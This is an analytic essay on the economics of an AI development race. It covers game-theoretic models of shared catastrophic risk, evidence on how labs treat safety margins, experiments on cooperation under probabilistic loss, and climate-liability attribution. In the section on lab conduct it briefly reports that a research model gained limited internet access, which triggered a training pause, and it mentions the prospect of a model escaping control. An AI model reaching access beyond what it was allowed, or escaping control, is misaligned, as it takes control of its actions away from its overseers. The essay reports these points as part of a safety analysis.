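If its rival is careful, the lab should be careful too, since spending 40 removes an expected loss of 50. If its rival is careless, the same spending lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 50%. This reduces the expected loss by 25, so the lab does better not to spend the 40. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither lab can do better by changing its choice alone. In one, both labs are careful and each spends 40. In the other, both are careless and each has an expected loss of 75.

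More generally, let p be the chance that a careless lab causes a catastrophe, q the same chance for its rival, and L the lab's loss. Being careful is worth pL to the lab if its rival is careful, but only p(1 − q)L if its rival is careless, because the lab's caution helps only if the rival doesn't cause a catastrophe anyway. When the cost of safety lies between these two values for each lab, it is stable for both labs to be careful and also for both to be careless.

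This effect is weak when the risks are small. If each careless lab had a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the rival's behavior would change a lab's decision only if safety cost between 9 and 10. The effect grows stronger as more parties join. Heal and Kunreuther report that in a very large network where nobody has protection, any one owner's incentive to buy protection approaches zero.

A lab may also be careless because it ignores the harm to others. If safety cost 60 in the example, neither lab would invest in it, even with a careful rival, because it would reduce the lab's own expected loss by only 50. But it would also reduce the rival's expected loss by 50 and benefit the rest of humanity.

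A single party can sometimes change what all the others do. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping and give an example with three computers. Two of them each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and spreading it, and the third has a 50% chance. An infection costs each owner 1,000, and protection costs the first two owners 85 each. While nobody has protection, it is worth 45 to each of the first two. Once the third owner buys it, its value to the other two doubles to 90, so they both buy it.

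The third owner needs an outside reason to go first, such as a subsidy or a regulation. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if a small group can tip everyone else, the smallest such group consists of the parties who impose the greatest risk on others. For AI, that would mean starting with the most dangerous lab. A lab that is already careful has little risk left to remove, so becoming more careful is unlikely to tip anyone.

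### Why the shared loss can cancel out

Nobody in these examples wins anything by being first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan adds a prize. Two players are developing AGI, and the race ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it. The other becomes the follower. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. A safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. Their expected payoffs are

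leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better than following whenever (1 − 2S)πV > I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and is worth 20, a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each player, the investment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI. The leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower −20. Each player would rather lead, even though leading has a negative expected payoff. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −194 and −200, and leading would still be better by 6.

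With the original numbers, leading beats following once V exceeds 12.5, but players expect to gain from deploying only once V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region, where players rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off. Raising the harm from a disaster to 1,000 moves the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. The region grows with the size of the catastrophe because players still deploy at the same point but need a higher V to expect a gain.

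Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that can retaliate expects to survive if it does not attack, so it can avoid the damage of a war by not starting one. Because that damage is a reason against attacking but not against waiting, a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then by its estimate going first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 to a player that counts disaster as a loss of 100, and 100 to one that counts it as a loss of 1,000, so the players who fear disaster most may race hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. At most one of them can be right that his lab is the safest, though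 all three may sincerely believe it.

The cancellation depends on what the player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys now at a 20% risk. If neither player deployed, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −14 for leading or −20 for following. If the rival would instead deploy after another year, and safety research raised the chance of a safe AGI to 90% by then, a player who held back could expect −10, compared with −14 for leading now. With a loss of 1,000, holding back would give −100 and leading −194, so the larger catastrophe would be a much stronger reason to wait.

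The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. An essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so a lab that races ahead often speeds up its rivals too. It adds that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. In the example with a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower can expect 40% of the value.

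### When a larger loss brings restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough shared loss can make restraint stable. In their basic model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less safety work. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the second gets a smaller amount, B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

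A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, it gains 20. When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but each then gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both kept to the baseline.

When c is 30, accelerating alone gives a country 50 instead of 60. If each expects the other to hold back, neither wants to accelerate, so restraint is stable.

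Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating and 40 − c by holding back, so the shared loss cancels, as it does in Tan's model. In both models, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, but the models differ on whether it should be sure. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his own model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default.

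Both models also assume that a second racer adds no risk. In Tan's model, only one AGI is deployed. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that changing this could change what the countries do. If two racing labs make separate draws, a lab that holds back removes its own draws even if its rival keeps going, so the loss no longer cancels completely. In the earlier example of two labs, the second careless lab raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 75%. The cancellation therefore describes a race with one decisive draw better than one in which every lab keeps adding to the risk.

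In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate until one of them develops AGI, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that accelerates would lose many years of mutual restraint. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

Others reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but may race if it doubts the other will hold back. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to raise the risk of war between great powers. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a government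 that races because it fears a rival may help create that rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

Trust matters less if each side can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. Every advance raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped.

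If a firm's equally advanced rival has just stopped, the firm continues only while the percentage gain in its future profits exceeds the chance of disaster. For example, it continues if another month of development would raise those profits by 2% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, but stops if the chance is 3%. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past the point where the two percentages are equal, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too.

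If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the first to stop may just fall behind. The model then has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster eventually becomes certain. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops, this happens in every equilibrium. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust, learning of a stop sooner can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

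*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models a race in which capability outpaces a steadily rising safety threshold and firms can slow down and speed up again. Suppose a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up 1 percentage point of monthly profit growth. If the leader slows alone, it gives up 2 percentage points, because its rival continues at full speed.

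What the firms do depends on these two figures. Suppose the chance of disaster is the same every month that the leader is ahead of safety. If that chance is below 1%, the firms can't sustain a slow pace together. Between 1% and 2%, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 2%, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, since even a leader whose rival never slows gains by staying at the safety threshold for a while. Greater danger therefore leads the firms to show more restraint, even though they care only about their own profits.

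Pacing works because the leader's capability alone determines the risk, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer, at least until its rival catches up. Pacing also requires firms to know how far their rivals have got. If labs can keep their most capable models secret for long enough, pacing breaks down in the middle range, because a lab that cheats can build a large lead before anyone responds.

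### Three labs and a prize

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a prize that favors speed. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

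Suppose a lab considers finishing a month later. It would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money would come later, and another 2.5% because a rival would be more likely to win the prize. The extra month of safety research would make the lab's own work less dangerous. That would protect all three labs' stakes equally, but the lab counts only its own stake, a third of the total. It will therefore accept the delay only if the month's benefit to all three labs is at least three times its own 2.75% loss, or about 8.3%.

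Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so none falls behind. The only loss from a month's delay is then the 0.25%, and the labs count the whole benefit. They therefore accept the delay for a thirty-third of the safety gain that a racing lab would require. The table shows the results when a full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
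|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule would maximize the three labs' combined profit. It leaves out customers and everyone else whom a catastrophe would hurt. The rule cuts capability research almost to nothing, but takeoff finishes in under six years because the labs' computing power keeps doubling every six months. For the same reason, halving research from 50% to 25% adds only about four months.

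If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. If the rivals stayed at 50%, the chance would be about 61%, so most of the gain comes directly from the cautious lab's own cut. Gan warns that rivals won't always slow down. With a smaller prize, they would respond to a slight cut by speeding up.

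The result differs from Tan's because each lab in this model adds its own hazard. A lab that holds back removes nearly all of its own hazard even if its rivals keep racing. But it can't remove theirs, and it gives up much of its chance of winning the prize.

Gan also tries to separate the two reasons for racing, which are the prize for finishing early and the harm to rivals that each lab ignores. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if labs first take full account of the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the race for the prize then closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the race for the prize closes 65% of the gap.

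The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of delay gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. With both causes present, labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability. They would spend 0.33% without the prize, or 3.1% if they counted all the hazard they add. Quoting the 91% alone would therefore overstate the prize's role.

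The prize also matters less when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the calculation for a full-speed race with a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would reduce to about 4%. Removing the race for the prize closes 69% of that gap if it is the first cause removed and 20% if it is the second. The average is 44%, so the harm that labs ignore is the larger cause on average.

Gan describes all these inputs as illustrative, so they form a scenario rather than an estimate of any real lab's risk. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it can't show that competition explains the speed of real labs.

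Those assumptions fail at low levels of danger. If a full-speed race carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a race for the prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, although Gan notes that the figure for a very fast takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The labs in the model also fix their research share in advance, so they can't use the threats that sustain cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

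More competitors can also mean more danger in other models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. This result resembles Tan's suicide region, but it depends on how many firms compete. In Gan's model, each additional lab has its own computing power, so the danger doesn't come from spreading a fixed supply more thinly.

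Competition can instead cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's deployment. This could work for faults that people survive, but not for a mistake that ended civilization. The paper also finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. The labs' shared methods might therefore make each lab hastier, even though they can lower the total risk by making the labs fail together.

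### How labs treat their safety margins

Lab leaders often talk as if they were in a coordination game, where each would hold back if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would want to keep racing even if the other stopped. But lab leaders risk little by giving such answers, as with the endorsements of a slower pace in September, so the answers are weak evidence of what the labs would do.

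The labs' conduct gives some evidence that competition reduces safety margins. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models for dangerous abilities, down from months previously. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but testers who have only days are less likely to find a dangerous ability that takes weeks to discover.

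Tan points to OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, after both of the team's leaders resigned. A company can disband a team and still continue the team's work, so this is weaker evidence than a cut in testing time. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. That is good evidence that Google was hurrying, but longer hours don't necessarily mean less safety work.

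Some labs' written rules also account for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

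Heal and Kunreuther's reasoning gives this clause some support, because one lab's safeguards achieve less when another lab has already created the same danger. But those safeguards still provide most of their benefit unless the rival's risk is very high. Such a clause is easier to defend for a danger the rival has already made available to everyone, such as instructions for a weapon, than for the chance that OpenAI's own model escapes control.

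Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is similar evidence, since an executive explained it by pointing to competitors. Both companies made their restraint depend at least partly on what others do, as labs in a coordination game would, so one careless lab could weaken the others' safeguards.

OpenAI has since provided counterevidence. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The 2025 clause predates these requirements, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI reasoned then than of what it would do now.

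The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab never slows down unless its rivals do. But it lasted eleven days, a small part of a lead of several months. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that its rivals did not share, since it would have faced lawsuits and lost customers if one of its models had broken into somebody's computers. A cost that falls on one lab does not cancel out, which is why Tan proposes making labs liable for unsafe deployment. The pause therefore shows that a lab will stop for a danger to itself, but it is weaker evidence that a lab would stop for a danger that all labs share.

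On September 29, while the pause was still in effect, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary. It also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan points out, so none of them fell behind the others by signing it.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November is harder to explain by self-interest alone. It was longer than OpenAI's, and its purpose was to improve alignment and security rather than to deal with an accident. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the delay reduced Anthropic's lead. If it did, it is the best evidence so far that a lab will accept a loss to reduce a shared risk.

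## Do people cooperate more to cut a probability or a damage?

Economic models of an AI race assume that labs work out what is best for them, but people often behave differently. Economists can study how people behave by paying volunteers to play games with a shared risk. One experiment at the University of Hamburg compares accumulated damage with accumulated catastrophe probability, using versions of a game that differ mainly in which of the two cooperation reduces.

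### The Hamburg experiment

Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017), in *Is Adversity a School of Wisdom?*, put 280 students into groups of four. In each round every player received 25 talers, worth one euro cent each, and chose whether to pay 5 for an action that protected the whole group. If nobody paid, each player's expected loss was 10. Each payment reduced everyone's expected loss by 2, but it did so in a different way in each version:

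- **Certain damage.** Everyone loses 10, and each payment cuts that loss by 2.
- **Size of a chance damage.** There is a 50% chance that everyone loses 20, and each payment cuts the loss by 4.
- **Probability of a damage.** There is again a 50% chance that everyone loses 20, and each payment cuts the chance by 10 percentage points.

A fourth version was the same as the third, except that after each round the players learned whether the damage would have happened if none, one, two, three or all of them had paid.

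Paying 5 talers saves a player only 2, but it saves the group 8. If all four players pay, each can expect to keep 18 talers a round, compared with 15 if nobody does. The game is therefore a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game had a 20% chance of ending after every round, and when it ended the computer formed new groups. Everyone played seven games, 34 rounds in all.

Repetition makes cooperation possible even among selfish players. Suppose three players pay, and each will stop for good if another stops. A player who stops gains 3 talers immediately but loses 1 in every later round. Since the player can expect four more rounds, continuing to pay is slightly better. Two players can't sustain cooperation this way, because each would keep only 14 talers, less than if nobody paid.

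These sums are the same in every version for players who care only about their average payoff, so standard theory predicts no difference in cooperation between the versions. Players who dislike risk should be most willing to pay when it reduces the size of an uncertain damage, because that makes the worst outcome less bad. Paying to reduce the probability makes the worst outcome worse, since a player who paid ends the round with nothing if the damage still occurs, while one who didn't pay keeps 5. Köke and colleagues therefore predicted less cooperation in the probability version than in the version with certain damage.

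They found the opposite. The table shows the share of players who paid.

| What a payment reduced | First round of the experiment | All rounds | Last round of each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain damage | 53% | 26% | 20% |
| The size of a chance damage | 58% | 38% | 36% |
| The probability of a damage | 68% | 59% | 57% |
| The probability, with extra feedback | 67% | 54% | 51% |

Cooperation was 33 percentage points higher when it reduced the probability of damage than when it reduced damage that was certain to occur, and 21 points higher than when it reduced the size of damage that might occur. With 59% of players paying, the probability of damage fell from 50% to about 26%. The students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who paid.

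Some of the gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had experienced a loss, but it was only weakly significant then. It widened because cooperation declined much more in the other versions. Players mixed only within sets of eight, so each version has eight or nine independent sets. That is enough to rank the versions but not to measure the gaps between them precisely.

### How players reacted to a loss

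In the probability version, players were more likely to change their choice after a round in which the damage occurred. Of those who had not paid, 22% paid in the next round if the damage had occurred, compared with 13% if it hadn't. Of those who had paid, 79% paid again after a damage and 90% after a round without one.

The effect on players who had not paid is the less certain of the two. When payments reduced the size of a chance damage, they were about as likely to start paying after a quiet round (17%) as after a damage (16%). In the version with extra feedback on the probability, they were more likely to start after a quiet round (31%) than after a damage (23%). In a statistical analysis that allows for what the other players did, a damage made them more likely to pay in the two versions without extra feedback, but not in the version with it.

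*Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, a later version of the paper, reports the same advantage for cutting probability. The 2017 version stressed that a round without a loss reinforces cooperation, but the later version describes it as reinforcing whatever the player chose. In AI development, a long period without a catastrophe might therefore encourage both careful and careless labs to continue as they are.

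Köke and colleagues explain their results through regret. When the damage is certain, a payment always costs a player 3 talers more than it saves. When the damage is uncertain and payments reduce its size, paying leaves the player 1 taler worse off if the damage occurs and 5 talers worse off if it doesn't. In both versions, a player who looks back will conclude that not paying would have been better.

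In the probability version, a single player's choice decides the outcome in 10% of rounds. In those rounds paying 5 saves 20, so it is better by 15. In the other 90% it wastes 5. Suppose players keep a running total of how much better each option would have been, and choose each option in proportion to its total. An average round adds 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 to the total for paying and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the total for not paying. The share who pay then approaches

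1.5/(1.5 + 4.5) = 25%,

whereas in the other two versions it approaches zero. Players who expect to feel such regret might also be more willing to pay in the first round.

This explains why cooperation lasted longer in the probability version, but not why it stayed above 50%. It also doesn't explain a result from the version where payments reduced the size of any damage that occurred by chance. In that version, 76% of players who had paid did so again after a round without damage, but only 65% did after a round with damage, even though they had less reason to regret paying when damage occurred.

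### Why pairs behaved differently

Experiments with pairs of players had very different results. In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) had 520 people, mostly students, play ten-round games in which protection cost 12. In the certain version, each player lost 10 if one was unprotected and 16 if both were. In one of the chance versions, a single unprotected player exposed both to a 40% chance of losing 25, and two unprotected players raised that chance to 64%. The 64% comes from the combination formula, 1 − 0.6², and the expected losses are again 10 and 16.

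Players paid for protection 57% of the time when losses were certain, but only 31% of the time when losses depended on chance. Hiding the other player's choice made little difference, with 35% paying, although Kunreuther and colleagues had expected it to reduce cooperation.

Often no loss occurred even though only one player had paid. The player who hadn't paid was then less likely to reciprocate by paying in the next round than after a loss.

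Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison with 202 people and also had teams of three play against each other. Protection cost 45. In the chance version, if only one player was unprotected, that player had a 40% chance of losing 100 and the other had a 20% chance of the same loss. If neither had protection, each had a 52% chance of losing 100. In the certain version, players instead lost the average amount for each gamble.

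The table puts the three experiments side by side. In the last column, paying reduces the probability of a loss.

| Players | Paid when the loss was certain | Paid when the loss was a matter of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four individuals, protection costs 5 | 26% | 59% |
| Two individuals, protection costs 12 | 57% | 31% |
| Two individuals, protection costs 45 | 78% | 22% |
| Two teams of three, protection costs 45 | 32% | 52% |

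Chance raised cooperation by 33 points among the Hamburg students and by 20 points among teams, but lowered it by 26 and 56 points among pairs of individuals.

Regret can't explain how the pairs behaved. In the version of Kunreuther and colleagues' game with certain payoffs, not paying is always better in hindsight, by 2 or 6 talers. In the version with a 40% chance of loss, a player whose partner has paid would, in 40% of rounds, have done better by paying. Regret should therefore have made the pairs cooperate more when the loss was left to chance, as in Hamburg.

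A likelier explanation is that pairs can reciprocate. When a loss is certain, each player in a pair knows exactly what the other did and can respond to that person alone. Chance interferes with this, because a player who doesn't pay may suffer no loss. In a group of four, anyone who stops paying to punish one free rider also hurts the other two players, who may have done nothing wrong, so there was less reciprocity among the Hamburg students for chance to disrupt.

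The rule for ending the game may matter too. The pairs knew that they would play exactly ten rounds, so a threat to stop cooperating became weaker as the end approached. The Hamburg students never knew which round would be the last. None of these experiments varied the number of players and the ending rule separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Other experiments do not settle the matter, since chance evidently does not have one fixed effect on cooperation. In one treatment of an early experiment, reported in *The Voluntary Contributions Mechanism with Uncertain Group Payoffs*, Dickinson had larger contributions make the group more likely to receive a shared benefit. He found that uncertainty in itself lowered individual contributions but not group contributions. Vesely and Wengström found in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* that risk prevented the usual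 decline in cooperation, whether it affected players separately or together.

### What teams said to each other

The results for teams are especially relevant to AI labs, where people make decisions together. Gong and colleagues recorded many of the teams' discussions. When losses were certain, 13 of 14 teams accepted every suggestion from a member to stop paying and earn more. When losses were uncertain, 11 of 30 teams rejected such a suggestion at least once, and most of the rejections were about risk. In half of the teams facing certain losses, but only 17% of those facing uncertain losses, a member worked out that not paying was more profitable whatever the other team did.

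Gong and colleagues suggest that a team member who proposes saving money on protection expects to feel guilty and be blamed if a large loss follows. They also think members feel pressure to be considerate toward the other team when it is unclear which choice is the clever one. They acknowledge that their data can neither confirm nor refute these explanations.

Both explanations might fail in an AI race. A lab employs people who can calculate the commercial advantage of an early release, so it could behave more like the teams that faced certain losses. Fear of blame would also deter a lab less if nobody would survive the catastrophe to blame it.

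### Rare losses

The Hamburg experiment never tested a small probability, since a 10% chance of damage remained even if all four students paid. Kunreuther and colleagues varied the probability and made rarer losses larger to keep the expected loss about the same. Players paid for protection 41% of the time when they faced a 60% chance of losing 19, 31% of the time with a 40% chance of losing 25, and 26% of the time with a 20% chance of losing 50. Of the two drops in payment, only the first is statistically clear.

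People who protect only themselves show the same tendency. When the expected loss is the same, they buy protection more often against a common small loss than against a rare large one. Most of them react to what happened in earlier rounds, even when they know the exact odds from the start. They keep trying both options when losses are common but experiment very little when losses are rare, so someone who starts without protection against a rare loss is likely to stay without it.

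Some evidence points in the other direction. Köke and colleagues mention an experiment by Keser and Montmarquette (2008) in which people contributed less toward reducing a shared risk when its initial probability was higher. They also contributed less when they did not know the odds. The first result is mildly encouraging for small AI risks, but the second is not, because nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe.

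### A simulated AI race

In these games, nobody gains by getting ahead of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other, and chose safe or unsafe development in each round.

Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Each round also paid a small income:

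| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was its share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 90%, a company that chose unsafe development in a third of its rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

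Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected participants to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but they did not. They later added the 10% version. The test statistics show more unsafe choices there than at 60% or 90%, although one of the paper's captions gives the opposite direction.

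The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses safe development. A company that does the same can expect 59 points. If it chooses unsafe development just once, it wins the whole prize, and its chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum. Its expected score rises to about 103 points with a maximum of 60% and 99 with a maximum of 90%, a large gain in both cases.

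The main findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. In the strongest finding, participants had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two participants who are both reckless throughout will seem to be copying each other. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

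The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both companies had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so companies that were behind took more risks. This result is only just significant, and isn't significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. If a company had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate points the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, being behind had no clear effect.

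The researchers warn that these links do not prove that one move caused the next. Still, the response to a rival's last move resembles the way some labs have made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

In this game, a setback could ruin only the winner, so participants had no reason to fear a reckless rival except as a competitor. In an AI race, the lab that falls behind would also suffer in any catastrophe the leader caused. That might make it more willing to seek an agreement or more determined to overtake a rival it considers careless, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

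### From students to labs

The Hamburg students faced a 50% chance of losing 20 cents and could always keep playing after a loss. They had plenty of chances to learn, since over 34 rounds each student had a 97% chance (1 − 0.9^34) of playing at least one round in which their own choice decided whether the damage occurred.

Suppose each payment cut the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, and the damage was 2,000 talers instead of 20. A payment would still reduce each player's expected loss by 2 talers, but a player would have only about a 3% chance of making a decisive choice in 34 rounds. Almost everyone would find that their payments had made no difference. If the damage also ended the game for good, nobody could learn from causing it. Players who had never paid and were still in the game would have been right every time in hindsight. A lab that skips safety tests and causes no catastrophe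 is in a similar position.

The students' behavior offers some hope that people can cooperate without such lessons. After a quiet round in the probability version, 10% of those who had paid stopped, and 13% of those who hadn't paid started. If those rates continued through an unbroken series of quiet rounds, the share paying would settle where the two flows balance:

0.13/(0.10 + 0.13) = 57%.

The same calculation for an unbroken series of damages gives 51%. On these figures, people cooperate even without frequent losses to remind them of the danger. But the students knew that the risk was high and had usually seen a loss recently. Someone who had seen a hundred rounds without a loss might be much quicker to stop paying.

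Anticipated regret may carry over to rare catastrophes better than learning does, because people can imagine a loss they have never experienced. The only direct evidence comes from the first round of the Hamburg experiment, before anyone had suffered a loss, when 68% paid to cut a probability and 53% paid to cut a certain damage. That 15-point gap is less than half the gap over the whole experiment.

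Based on their results, Köke and colleagues think that shifting public attention from preventing disasters to reducing their impact could make voluntary cooperation harder to sustain. If that applies to AI, governments that emphasize society's resilience over preventing a catastrophe might make labs less willing to hold back. Building resilience could still be worthwhile, since it helps even when no lab cooperates.

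No experiment described here combines a small chance of shared ruin with a prize for being first. The Hamburg game has no such prize, though its players share the loss. The simulated race offers one, but the loss is private. A new experiment could have teams compete for a large payment, with a small chance in every round that an unsafe choice wipes out everyone's earnings and ends the session. It would need many sessions, because most would finish without a loss.

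## How can the risk be measured before a catastrophe?

People usually measure harm by studying harm that has already happened, but an estimate of the chance that AI labs will cause a catastrophe is useful only if it is made before the catastrophe. Researchers can repeat an experiment in which participants risk a shared loss until some sessions end in one, but nobody can do this with real labs.

### Tracing damage to emitters

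Accumulated damage leaves evidence to study. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) estimate how much income the world lost to extreme heat because of individual fossil fuel companies. They count emissions both from producing the fuel and from customers burning it. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions. The difference is the warming that company caused. They then use patterns from 80 more detailed simulations to estimate how much this warming intensified extreme heat in each region, and an equation based on past economic data to estimate the resulting loss of income.

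By this method, heat caused by the emissions of 111 companies cost the world economy about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020, and for $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses.

These ranges are wide, and the figures cover only extreme heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* says that people in western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene did more than $50 billion of damage in 2024, could not easily use the method. Courts have not yet settled whether emitters are liable for such losses. Still, even the low estimate for Chevron links a large loss to a specific company.

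The contributions measured by removing one party at a time don't add up to the total. In the earlier comparison, removing any one of the three emitters avoids 5 of the 9 units of damage, so their separate contributions add up to 15 units. Removing any one of the three labs lowers the 75% risk by 14.7 percentage points, so their contributions add up to only about 44 points.

A bigger obstacle for AI is the lack of a reliable model that can be run with one lab left out. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, but there are no past AI catastrophes against which to check a model of how training runs lead to one.

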